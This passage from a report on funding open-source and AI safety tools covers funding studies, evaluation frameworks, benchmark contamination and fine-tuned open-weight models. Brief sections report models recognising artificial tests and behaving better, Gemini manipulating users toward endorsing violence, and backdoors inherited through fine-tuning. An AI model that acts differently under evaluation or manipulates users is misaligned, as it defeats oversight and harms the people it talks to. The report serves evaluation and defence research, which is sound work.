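In Python, projects with each kind of funding in the table scored higher than unfunded ones, and the differences were statistically significant. In npm, this was true only of projects funded through Open Collective or through sponsorship for organisations. Meyers and colleagues answer the question of whether more money brings better security with "kind of".

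The Python result depends on the 81 projects with two or more funding sources, which averaged about 6.5. The 214 with a single source averaged 5.25, barely more than the unfunded ones. The npm figures are also inconsistent. In the study's breakdown by number of funders, funded npm projects average about 4.5 and unfunded ones 4.21, but the overall comparison doesn't show this gap.

The study found almost no difference between funded and unfunded projects in code review, the main thing missing at Log4j. Funded projects as a whole scored 0.03 points lower on that check in Python and 0.10 points lower in npm. Only projects on Open Collective did clearly better in both. The largest gap was 6.5 points, for security policies at npm projects that Tidelift supports. Tidelift's terms require such a policy, and a file with the right name is enough to pass the check.

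The study also has no data on how much money each project received. It didn't count staff time either, so its "unfunded" projects may include some with full-time company engineers. And well-run projects may be better at attracting money, as Meyers and colleagues acknowledge.

One study provides evidence that funding can come before improvement. Tidelift paid 26 projects to improve particular Scorecard results, and over 20 months their ratings rose steadily while those of other projects stayed flat or fell. So maintainers will adopt specific practices if somebody pays for them. But Tidelift ran the study itself, on a small group, and measured success by the same ratings it was paying to raise.

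### Whether a better rating means safer software

Zahan and Williams tested this on about 146,000 npm packages. Higher-rated packages had fewer known, unrepaired vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies sooner, and both results held when the researchers matched packages with similar characteristics. Higher-rated packages also seemed quicker to replace dependencies that had known flaws, but the matched comparison suggested that differences between the projects might explain this. An earlier study of 2,422 packages, led by Zahan, found, however, that packages with better practices had more vulnerabilities. The newer study deserves more weight because it is much larger and also counts flaws in dependencies.

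Its outcomes still cover only part of security. Heartbleed would not have appeared in a count of known vulnerabilities until April 2014, after two years in the code. Quick updates aren't always safer either, since the xz backdoor reached the systems that adopted new versions first. A good rating is therefore better evidence of how a project handles known problems than of how likely it is to contain a serious undiscovered flaw.

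### Estimating what would have happened without the grant

*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026), a study of the Sovereign Tech Fund, gives the most direct estimate of what public money changed. It covers four projects from the fund's first round: curl, the Fortran programming language, and the services that distribute packages for Python and Ruby. It compares the 12 repositories where the funded work took place with 62 unfunded ones.

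The study uses a form of the synthetic control method, which compares each funded project with a weighted average of several unfunded ones. Suppose that for years before a grant, a project's commits (recorded changes to its code) closely followed an average weighted 60% to project A and 40% to project B. Just before the grant, A has 100 commits a quarter and B has 50, so the weighted average is 80, the same as the funded project's total. A year later, A has 110 and B has 60, so the average is 90. If the funded project has 150, the estimated effect of the grant is 60 extra commits a quarter.

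The version in the study can handle several funded projects with different starting dates. It finds patterns of change that the unfunded repositories share, works out how closely each funded repository followed those patterns before its grant, and continues them to estimate what would have happened next. The estimated effects were these:

| Outcome | Estimated change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.0001 |
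| Merged (accepted) changes | +176% | 0.04 |
| Commits | +144% | 0.006 |
| Newly proposed changes | +138% | 0.04 |
| Closed issues | +127% | 0.16 |
| Contributors | +3% | 0.93 |
| Releases | −48% | 0.06 |

The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least this far from zero if the funding had no effect. The study reports effects as natural logarithms. The figure for commits is 0.891, and e (about 2.718) raised to that power is 2.44, so the funded repositories had an estimated 2.44 times as many commits as they would have had without the funding, a rise of 144%. The last three percentages in the table are converted from the study's logarithms in the same way.

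Domenech Burin concludes that the funding led existing contributors to do more but did not attract new ones, and found no clear evidence that it reduced the backlog. This fits the prediction that funding brings limited relief when few people can review the work. But the estimated effect on closed issues is large and positive, and the sample may be too small to confirm it. The curl contract alone paid for work on 122 known bugs.

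The possible fall in releases could matter more to users, who usually get fixes only when a project publishes a new version. Its p-value of 0.06 just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. But the study tests seven outcomes, and each test adds a chance of a false positive. Under a common correction that divides the threshold by seven, only the results for commits and new issues remain significant.

### How far to trust these estimates

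Domenech Burin is a data scientist at the Sovereign Tech Agency, which runs the fund, so this is not an outside evaluation. The sample is effectively smaller than 12 repositories because they belong to only four projects, and results within a project may be correlated. The confidence intervals are wide, and the study presents its results as indications of direction rather than precise measurements.

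The matching was also imperfect. Domenech Burin chose unfunded repositories that resembled the funded ones on six characteristics, such as how many other programs depended on them. The two groups met the usual standard of similarity on only three of the six. One of the other three was the number of users who had bookmarked the repository, and the groups differed more on it after matching than before.

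The study also reports an impossible 54 quarters of pre-funding data in a series that starts in 2015. There are only 32 quarters from the start of 2015 to the end of 2022, the year the fund began, and only 46 to the middle of 2026. The error may be in the text and not in the calculations, but it needs correcting because the method depends on the pre-funding years.

Even a perfect estimate of these outcomes would not measure security. The fund pays people to work on code, so more commits are close to what it paid for. Some contracts were for new features, which can introduce new flaws. The 249% rise in new issues might reflect growing interest from users or more unfinished work for maintainers.

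A second paper, *Building a Method* (Domenech Burin, 2026), explains why the agency finds it hard to get better evidence. Fewer commits can mean that a project needs less work. Projects also often have several funders at once, so it is hard to credit a change to any one of them.

The agency therefore chooses measures to suit each contract. At curl, for example, it looks at how many issues the developers closed and how long a typical issue took to close. This is fairer than judging every project by its commits, but it makes projects harder to compare. The agency could also choose flattering measures after the work is finished. It plans to set the measures when projects apply, which could prevent this.

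The paper states that a change after funding doesn't prove that the funding caused it. Even describing the change can be hard, because there is no historical record of Scorecard's individual checks. The agency's researchers commissioned a tool that reconstructs some of these checks from old versions of the code. They also depend heavily on ecosyste.ms, a free database of open-source activity, and the paper warns that underfunding and reliance on a single maintainer also threaten the research tools.

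### What small donations do

GitHub Sponsors, which started in May 2019, lets anyone give money to a developer monthly or once. *Who, What, Why and How* (2021) examined 8,028 developers who had signed up to receive donations and found that only 14.1% had ever received one. Donations led to a slight, short-lived rise in activity. Most developers and sponsors surveyed thought that useful work attracted donations, but the study found that a developer's standing in the community mattered most. Donations are therefore unlikely to reach an obscure maintainer of an essential library.

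Studies of donations to whole projects are a little more encouraging. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) describes earlier research in which projects that received donations had more commits for a short time and resolved issues faster. Active, popular projects were also more likely to receive money, so the donations may not have caused all of the improvement. According to *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026), more than 49,000 developers could accept donations through GitHub by March 2026, over three times as many as in June 2022. If the share who receive any is still as low as in 2021, most of them get nothing.

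A few dollars a month won't let anyone leave a job, so the weak results say little about what a salary would do.

### Whether pay weakens volunteers' motivation

Economists and psychologists have long worried that paying people for something they enjoy can make them less willing to do it for its own sake. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) looked for this effect among developers on GitHub Sponsors. Those who signed up became more productive after the scheme began, even though signing up didn't guarantee any money. But developers who then received sponsorship started fewer new repositories, and this effect was long-lasting. They also did less community work, though their coding effort did not decline similarly.

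The drop in new projects was similar however much sponsorship people received, which is some evidence that being paid changed how they felt about the work. Another explanation is that people tend to attract sponsors just after launching something successful, when they would have started fewer new projects anyway.

Starting fewer new projects might even improve maintenance, if developers spend the time on code that people already use. The decline in community work is more worrying, since answering users and helping newcomers are part of maintenance and others may be unwilling to do them. The paper finds that the scheme's overall effect on new work appears to be positive, so its summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Open-Source Software Creators*, oversimplifies when it says that financial rewards may discourage these developers.

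Paying some developers can also affect the volunteers who aren't paid. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on the Rust programming language in which some volunteers were prejudiced against paid developers, for example thinking they cared little about documentation. The paid developers contributed more often and built more features. If that is typical, a funder who wants maintenance should require it in the contract.

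The evidence for steady salaries is better, though it comes from case studies. Osborne and colleagues cite research on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where corporate sponsorship paid for full-time maintainers. The French government also supported the project with a €32 million grant, which at first favoured new work over maintenance but later helped with upkeep and stability. None of this suggests that pay generally drives volunteers away. The donation studies can't show whether it does, because a small public tip may affect people differently from a wage.

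### Whether grants displace private payments

In theory, a grant to a project with one large funder could let that funder cut its own contribution by the same amount. There seems to be no direct test of this in open source, and the indirect evidence is weak. At OpenSSL, donations paid for two developers alongside the two whom the Core Infrastructure Initiative funded, so one source did not immediately displace the other, but Heartbleed had just made funders more willing to give.

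In the Sovereign Tech Fund study, the number of contributors hardly changed after the grants. The number would probably have fallen if companies had withdrawn many of their engineers. But a company could halve an engineer's hours without changing the count, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate drop.

A proper test would record how many paid hours each company gave a project before and after a grant, and compare the change with that in similar projects that received no grant. It should include projects with one dominant company and projects that nobody was paying for, since theory predicts grants to displace company-paid work mainly in the first group.

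### A study that could settle the question

Domenech Burin proposes comparing funded projects with those that the Sovereign Tech Agency shortlisted but could not afford. These would have passed much of the same selection and shown that they wanted the money, so they are much better comparisons than repositories with similar numbers of users. Domenech Burin couldn't use them because they had not agreed to take part in research. Funders could ask every applicant to agree to this before choosing which projects to fund.

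If a funder scores its applicants, researchers could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. A lottery among equally good applicants would be better, because only luck would separate the two groups. Domenech Burin considers randomised experiments unlikely, since the agency relies on its staff's knowledge to choose projects. But when there is too little money for every good application, a lottery for the last few places would cost hardly anything extra. Few applicants would be near the cut-off in any one round, so several funders would need to combine their results.

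Serious incidents are too rare for the study to rely on counting them. Suppose 1% of projects have one each year and funding halves that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after a year, the study would need about 4,700 funded projects and as many unfunded ones. Even at the Sovereign Tech Fund's minimum of €50,000 per project, the grants would cost €235 million.

Researchers could instead have the same security reviewers spend equal time on funded and unfunded projects, without telling them which are which. The reviews would take place before the grants start, when they end, and again a few years later. Researchers should record how many serious flaws the reviewers found, how long each took to repair, and when the repair reached users. The last two matter because PHP's 2024 audit helped uncover a flaw that stayed unrepaired until October 2026. The reviewers should also check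 who can publish a release and whether it matches the source code, since a search for ordinary bugs could easily miss a backdoor like the one in xz.

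## Whether shared alignment tools and evaluations are underfunded

AI safety researchers also depend on free, shared code that someone has to maintain. But its users include several governments and a few very rich AI companies, and any one of them could pay for all the maintenance.

### What researchers share

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, together with the code that scores the answers. To run one, researchers need software that sends each task to the model, runs the model's commands where they can't do any damage, and records what happened. In *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, describes much of this supporting work as invisible, rarely documented and "developed from scratch by every team". In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free framework that does these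 jobs so that researchers only have to write the test. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests. The Language Model Evaluation Harness is an older framework, started in 2020. EleutherAI, the non-profit that develops it, calls it the standard tool for measuring open models.

Alignment tools are shared software for studying or improving how well a model does what its developers and users intend. Some help with interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. TransformerLens lets a researcher load any of more than 9,000 open models, record the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, and change them to see what happens. Neuronpedia is a website for searching more than 50 million patterns that researchers have found inside models.

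Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automatically tests how AI models behave. One model, the auditor, simulates a situation and talks to the model being tested. Another, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for problems such as deception, flattery or helping with harmful requests.

Researchers also publish the test questions themselves, in sets called benchmarks. SWE-bench, one of the best known, tests whether models can repair real faults in open-source programs.

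### Who keeps the tools working

Inspect has the richest backer of these tools, UK AISI, which has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, built its evaluation platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. According to UK AISI, AI companies and other governments' safety institutes were also contributing by November 2024.

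UK AISI's *Inspect* had over 240 contributors by mid-2026, but a few people do most of the work. Repository data from about September 2025 list 1,613 proposed changes from 155 accounts. Three accounts proposed 1,000 of them, and two of those three appear to belong to Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. If he and one colleague had left, the project would have been in trouble even if it had plenty of money.

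Inspect Evals has a separate team, according to Jay Bailey, its head of technology. In autumn 2025 the non-profit Arcadia Impact, which was managing the collection under contract to UK AISI, asked to increase the project's staffing from 1.5 full-time posts to 3.0. Instead, budget constraints and a new requirement to pay 20% VAT out of the contract cut staffing to 1.2 posts, with £53,000 for three months. Arcadia calculated that its engineers needed at least 68 hours, apparently per week, to answer most bug reports and proposed changes on time, but it expected them to have fewer than 45.

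Arcadia asked for and received $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo, gave $10,000 from money he had been given to distribute. He wrote that a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over.

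The $50,000 raised the three-month budget to £90,000, so the shortfall had been £37,000. That is about 0.2% of UK AISI's own budget for three months, so inability to pay can't fully explain the shortfall. One of its researchers had called Inspect Evals "core to the work I do". UK AISI may have thought that 1.2 posts were enough, or the staff who used the tests may not have controlled the budget.

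The collection now has a new maintainer, which Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) identifies as a London non-profit. The maintainer now accepts code changes only from people it has approved in advance, though anyone else can report a fault and send records of the failed test. The notice gives no reason for the rule, but limiting who can make demands on maintainers is a natural response to the shortage of attention that Eghbal describes. Researchers can also keep a new test in their own repository and list it in a central register with a link. This saves the maintainers work but leaves the upkeep to each test's author, and Arcadia had described research code as "notoriously low quality".

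Smaller tools have depended on even less money. In 2025 Bryce Meyer, the main maintainer of TransformerLens, sought $10,000 for two months' work and $3,000 for a less experienced colleague. According to a supporter's comment on Manifund, more than 500 public repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta, METR, Apollo and Redwood Research. Meyer proposed to spend the first $13,000 on a new feature that would load almost any model, and only money beyond that on general support. This fits the prediction that new features attract money more readily than upkeep does.

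Meyer's appeal succeeded, and he later reported having enough money to work full time until the end of the year. The new version supports more than 9,000 models, up from about 200, and the project has a second maintainer. Larson writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that he and Meyer had worked together before on several complex projects. Meyer therefore had more basis for trust than Lasse Collin, who knew Jia Tan only through the internet.

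Neuronpedia also started with one person, Johnny Lin. Early on, he wrote that a three-month grant was about to run out and that he was paying for servers himself. The site's backers now include Anthropic and two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) still names Lin as the primary contributor. The site publishes research from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba, so it is useful to several competitors.

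Work on EleutherAI's harness is spread more evenly. An older count in the repository data for EleutherAI's *lm-eval* (2020) shows 872 changes by 59 people, the most active of whom made about 28%. In September 2025 the harness had 628 unresolved issue reports and proposed changes, compared with 75 for Inspect, but nearly eight times as many people had bookmarked it, so the backlogs were similar relative to the projects' popularity. The harness had no security policy, and its OpenSSF Scorecard rating was 5.8 out of 10, a little above the 5.17 average for the unfunded Python packages in the Atlantic Council's study.

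These tools also depend on one another. According to Neuronpedia (2023), the site uses EleutherAI's software to describe the patterns it displays and identifies models by their TransformerLens names. Many packages for Inspect and Petri come from one person's account on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. The Axios attack shows what a thief could do with such an account. Evaluators would be attractive targets because their computers may hold passwords for AI companies' services and sometimes give access to unreleased models.

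### A few users who could each pay

Part of this field fits well with Olson's exception for "privileged" groups, in which one member gains enough from a shared good to pay for it alone. UK AISI built Inspect because it needed a framework for its own tests. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and would presumably have needed something similar anyway.

Once a developer has built such a tool, giving it away can be cheap, and outsiders may improve it. A UK AISI engineer says that bug reports and requests from users of Inspect Evals were very useful in developing Inspect. An outside tester can also use the tool to check the developer's claims. Anthropic let UK AISI use Petri before releasing it, and the institute used it to build tests that were then run on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

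However, sharing also helps competitors, who can use a better test for deception the day it is published without paying to develop it. Suppose a tool costs $2 million to build and is worth $3 million to each of five developers, so any of them would gain by building it alone. If publishing it would cost the builder another $1.5 million in lost advantage and support for outside users, the builder would do better to keep it private. All five might then build their own, spending $10 million in total, when one shared tool would have cost $3.5 million.

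In this example everyone has the tool, but work is wasted on duplication. TransformerLens began because of a gap of this kind. Nanda had used an excellent internal tool, Garcon, on Anthropic's interpretability team, but after leaving he found little that was any good for independent researchers. He then wrote TransformerLens, borrowing heavily from Garcon's design. Outsiders got a tool similar to Anthropic's only because a former employee was frustrated enough to write one.

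Anthropic has since also published a library for tracing how a model reaches an answer. Two researchers on its fellowship programme built the library, and Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, added it to the Neuronpedia website.

### Faults that customers do not notice

A developer has an obvious reason to fix faults that annoy customers. If a model invents facts, customers complain or switch to a competitor. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire raised $150 million. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* reports that the company's methods halved one model's rate of invented answers, an improvement businesses will plausibly pay for.

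AI companies have less reason to pay for tests of behaviour that ordinary customers never see. FAR.AI, a non-profit, tested whether models would try to talk people into harmful views. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini refused direct requests to endorse mass violence but would try to manipulate a user into endorsing it. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points.

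Somebody who asks Gemini to manipulate another person is unlikely to complain when it does, and the person being manipulated may never find out. Google was the only major developer whose published safety framework covered manipulation, yet its model still had the fault. Its rivals had even less reason to look for such faults. Google acted once it knew, so the missing work in this case was the search, which cost far less than running an AI company. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, then gave FAR.AI $500,000 for further tests.

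Checking that an evaluation works is another neglected job. Arcadia wrote that people use many evaluations for high-stakes purposes their authors never planned for, such as testing models before release, and that the authors have too little incentive to do slow quality checks. Users at UK AISI and its US government equivalent, CAISI, told Arcadia that they didn't fully trust some of the evaluations and had to check those themselves. Each group was therefore repeating work that one maintainer could have done for everyone.

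Some of the faults were easy to miss. A new version of an outside data library broke some tests. Such changes can also leave a test running but alter its behavior without anyone noticing. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can break into a computer might unknowingly give it a broken command line, see it fail, and wrongly conclude that it isn't dangerous. Nobody outside would see an error, and a developer who is pleased with the result has little reason to look for one.

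Sharing can spread such a mistake. CAISI based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the public one in Inspect Evals. A fault in the original could therefore mislead two governments at once, although two teams using the same code are also more likely to find it.

### How use can wear out an evaluation

Unlike a software library, a benchmark can lose its value through use. AI companies train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model trained on it may memorize them, and its score would then no longer show how well it handles new questions.

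Suppose a model can really solve 60% of problems like those in a 500-question benchmark, but has memorised the answers to 100 of them. It gets those 100 right and solves 240 of the other 400, for a score of 68%. It would look better than a model that can solve 65% and has memorised none of the answers.

Contamination can mislead evaluators in either direction. A model may look more dangerous than it is because it has seen the answers to a hacking test, or more honest than it is because it has learned from its training data how to behave in a well-known honesty test.

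In economics, a common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people out of and that leaves less for others when someone uses it, such as a fishing ground. Published test questions fit this description better than that of a public good. Each developer that trains on them, even by accident, may get a slightly better score, but the test becomes less accurate for everyone.

Models can also recognise a test they have never seen if the situation looks artificial, and may then behave better than they would with real users. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and ways to make the tests more realistic, less than four months after Petri's first release. The third version, in May 2026, came with an add-on that can run tests using the real instructions and surrounding software that a model has in normal use. This kind of upkeep has to continue as long as models keep improving, whereas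 a bug in OpenSSL usually stays fixed once it is repaired.

Ordinary faults need repair too, and SWE-bench had many. In August 2024 OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to have programmers check a sample of its tasks, and published 500 that the programmers judged sound. Many of the others in the sample were too vague or rejected correct answers. OpenAI sells models that write code, so it had a strong commercial reason to want an accurate test. A year later, Arcadia was still citing SWE-bench as a recent example of faulty test data. A test for manipulation could have as many faults without any company having enough reason to pay for such a check.

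Keeping test questions secret protects them from contamination, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are fair. Secrecy also lets the test's owner sell it, which may help pay for upkeep, but the most likely buyers are the developers whose models it evaluates.

### Where the money comes from

The main shared fund run by industry is the AI Safety Fund, which began in late 2023 with over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* names the fund's company donors as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which also founded the Forum. Charitable donors included Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund has helped pay for shared tests, including one that checks whether models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses.

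The AI Safety Fund gets more applicants than it can fund. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the December 2025 recipients were chosen from more than 100 proposals. The fund has now made two rounds of grants, and Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains that its remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. Such grants are a poor fit for maintaining a software library, because that work has no end point.

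Governments provide more. Besides doing its own testing, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, a fund for alignment research that started with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Charities have also paid for small projects that many organisations need. The EvalEval Coalition, which has 400 members, designed a common format for recording test results. Researchers need a common format because the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark, and published results often leave out the conditions that would explain the difference. CAISI has adopted the format, and Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 for a public website where people can compare results.

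These amounts differ enormously:

| Source | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | £66 million a year | All of UK AISI's work |
| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million in total | Research grants since late 2023 |
| Founders Pledge | $763,000 in six months | Three grants for evaluations |
| Donors to Inspect Evals | $50,000 | Part of three months' upkeep |
| Donors to TransformerLens | $13,000 requested at first | Two months' work |
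| Investors in Goodfire | $150 million | A company's products and research |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because investors expect a return and most of UK AISI's budget pays for its own staff. But they show a pattern similar to open-source funding generally, with large sums going to organisations and new research while maintainers of shared tools have had to raise money for a few months at a time.

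The larger sources aren't secure either. Founders Pledge believes political support for UK AISI has weakened and that what took years to build "could be dismantled quickly". It gave $100,000 to a think tank that publicly defends Britain's AI safety work. Having made that grant, Founders Pledge has an interest in describing the danger as urgent, and UK AISI promises long-term resources on its recruitment page. But a future government could change that, and Inspect Evals has already had a contract shrink quickly.

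### When developers pay their evaluators

Who pays for a bug fix usually matters little, because anyone can check whether the program now works. It matters more for an evaluation, because somebody has to decide which behaviour to test, how hard to push the model and what score is worrying. An evaluator who needs the developer to renew its contract has a reason to choose milder tests, even if nobody asks for them. Credit-rating agencies have the same problem, because bond issuers pay for their ratings.

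Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem when it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs in May 2026. It said the move would help keep the tool independent of any AI company, so that others would see its results as neutral. Allaire founded Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also works on Inspect. The transfer gives outsiders control of Petri's code, but Anthropic still decides how to test its own models and which results to publish. The announcement also does not identify a long-term funder. If most of the money came from AI companies, Petri would be less independent than the transfer suggests.

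Open code makes a biased test easier to expose, because another group can run the same audit on the same model, change the scenarios, or use a different judge. This works only if somebody has the time and money to repeat the tests, and outsiders can't test a model before its release unless the developer lets them.

A shared fund also reduces any one developer's influence, because no company alone chooses who gets the money. The AI Safety Fund originally went further by having an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute (a different organisation from Meridian Labs). But the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has run the fund itself since then. The four competitors may still disagree about what to fund, which limits their influence as a group, but they would be more likely to agree to avoid a test that would embarrass them all.

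These organisations are also linked through their staff. According to Arcadia's proposal, one of its engineers was also working for Anthropic under a separate contract. Several of UK AISI's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These links don't show that anyone altered a result, and people with the right skills are so rare that a strict ban on such links might leave nobody to do the testing.

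Publicly funded evaluators can still depend on others. Founders Pledge notes that the British and American institutes work with developers on a voluntary basis, so a developer unhappy with their findings could refuse access next time. The EU's AI Office has had legal powers to enforce its rules on advanced models since August 2026, but it lacked the capacity to prepare all the tests it needed. Founders Pledge's $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to another non-profit, Apart Research, paid for manipulation tests for the Office, so donors were in effect covering part of a regulator's job. This creates a smaller conflict of interest than payment by Google or OpenAI would, but donations can stop at any time.

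### Whether commercial demand is enough

People who work with these tools tend to describe them as neglected. Nanda wrote that better open-source tooling has a clear benefit but "is often neglected", and Callum McDougall, who wrote a widely used interpretability course, described keeping libraries like TransformerLens running smoothly as neglected and difficult work. Both know the field well, but their own research or teaching depends on such tools. Nanda disclosed that he had created TransformerLens and that several of his projects would benefit from the grant.

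Goodfire is the best evidence for the opposite view, that customers will pay for safety research because they want reliable models. Its investors valued it at $1.25 billion, and Anthropic took part in an earlier $50 million round, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. The company argues that customers must be able to understand and correct models before trusting them with important work. It has also published some of its research, including a set of internal patterns from one of Meta's models that anyone can search on Neuronpedia.

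But Goodfire's main product is a platform for its own researchers and selected customers. Its success shows that businesses and investors value interpretability, and may well lead to discoveries that everyone can use. That success doesn't give the company a reason to maintain a free library for students, or to look for a fault that none of its customers has noticed. Investors can also be wrong about future demand, so a high valuation doesn't prove that customers will keep paying.

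Both views have some support, because they concern different work. Commercial customers pay for reliability, and large users build the frameworks they need. The case that work is underfunded is strongest for checking shared tests, replacing ones that are no longer useful, and searching for faults that harm people other than the customer. Nobody seems to have measured how much of this work goes undone, and most of the examples come from people who were seeking or giving funding.

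The sums are small for the main users. The £90,000 that Arcadia wanted for three months comes to £360,000 a year. If UK AISI, CAISI, METR and RAND, all of which used Inspect Evals, had shared that equally, each would have paid £90,000 a year, less than the cost of one engineer. They could also have made their payments conditional on checking existing tests before adding new ones.

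## Whether open-weight models are underfunded after release

An evaluation can reveal a fault in a model, but someone still has to fix it. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can fix it for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, has no control over the copies people already have.

### What others build from a released model

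Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns during training. An open-weight release normally includes the weights, a tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model reads), a licence and some documentation. It often leaves out the training data. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, a documentation page for a model by the French company Mistral, lists the collection of the model's training data as "Undisclosed". Without the training data, outsiders can run and alter a model but can't repeat its training.

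Other developers usually adapt the weights instead. They fine-tune a model by training it a little further on their own examples, such as medical questions. They also quantize models, storing the weights less precisely so that a smaller computer can run them. A company can then build the result into a product, as phone makers do with libcurl.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 known descendants in a family tree of five generations. If IBM corrected the original, the developers of those models would have to redo their work on the new version. If each had a 50% chance of doing so, the correction would reach a model four steps down about 6% of the time. Most use probably involves shorter chains, since *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports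 that models two or more steps from an original account for 7% of downloads.

About a third of the models that Laufer and colleagues studied had no model card, the document that describes a model and its uses. The cards also tended to get shorter as developers adapted one another's work. The owner of a derived model may therefore know as little about its origins as a carmaker knows about curl. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers can partly reconstruct a family tree of models from the weights alone, which could help them find the models that need a correction.

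### Inherited faults and new ones

*Inherited Weights* (2026) explains that fine-tuning usually changes only a small part of the information in a model. The new model keeps most of the original's knowledge and cultural assumptions, and it may also keep private text that the original memorised or a planted backdoor. Tan, Wen and colleagues found in *One Leak Away* (2025) that fine-tuned models also inherit weaknesses in the original's safeguards. These faults spread to fine-tuned models much as a flaw in a library spreads to the software that uses it.

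Fine-tuning can also damage safeguards that worked in the original model, even when the training examples are harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that two small models became less safe after training on general instructions that contained no safety-related questions.

The damage to safety varies greatly among models built from the same release. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested models on dangerous medical questions. A version of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave unsafe responses 1.6% of the time. UltraMedical, a medical model built from it, did so 61.2% of the time, while another medical model built from it did so only 4.8% of the time. UltraMedical's fault arose downstream, so a better Llama would not have repaired it. Similarly, some Linux distributions modified OpenSSH and thereby exposed it to the xz backdoor.

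Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, compared 12 public models with the official instruction-following version from the same family, either Meta's Llama-3.2-1B or Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. They scored each model out of 100 on four measures. The average losses were as follows, with a minus sign for an improvement:

| Measure | Llama family | Qwen family |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 4.9 | −0.7 |
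| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Answering harmless requests | −2.6 | 20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| Average of the four | 4.2 | 7.7 |

Nine of the 11 fine-tuned models were worse overall, but the largest losses were in general ability and, for Qwen, in willingness to answer harmless questions. The twelfth model is Meta's raw Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Leaving it out lowers the Llama family's overall loss from 4.2 points to about 2.6. Han and Takahashi also included some models that their makers had deliberately made less safe, so the averages can't show the effect of a typical fine-tune.

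### Why a model is harder to correct than a line of code

The Heartbleed fix did not change the rest of OpenSSL, and anyone could test it by sending a message that misstated its own length. A fault in a model, by contrast, may involve billions of weights, and changing them can alter unrelated behaviour.

Most outsiders can't afford to repeat a model's full training. Mistral trained Large 4, its trillion-parameter model, on 4,000 Nvidia chips for about two months (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, that costs about $23 million before staff and data. Running the standard version takes eight of Nvidia's B300 chips (KIberblick, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*), so many outsiders couldn't even test a repair on their own machines.

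Some corrections need much less work. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks between its preview and the release of the weights, mainly to improve its coding and security skills. In Mistral's own tests, the model's refusal rate for harmful hacking requests rose from about 95% to 97%.

Han and Takahashi produced something closer to a software patch. They averaged the original model's internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v, that roughly indicates a harmful request. For each affected set of weights W, the patch adds λv(vᵀW), where λ sets the strength. In their main versions for small models, λ is 0.2, so the part of a layer's output that points along v grows by 20% and the rest stays the same.

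Finding this direction took one or two minutes on a single older chip, and the same patch works on other models in the family without retraining. The patch recovered about 55% of the Llama family's overall loss and 36% of the Qwen family's. Patched Llama models did better than the original at refusing harmful requests. But the safety gains, especially for Qwen, could come with a loss of general ability or willingness to answer harmless questions. The test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to build the patch, so the patch may work less well on unfamiliar prompts.

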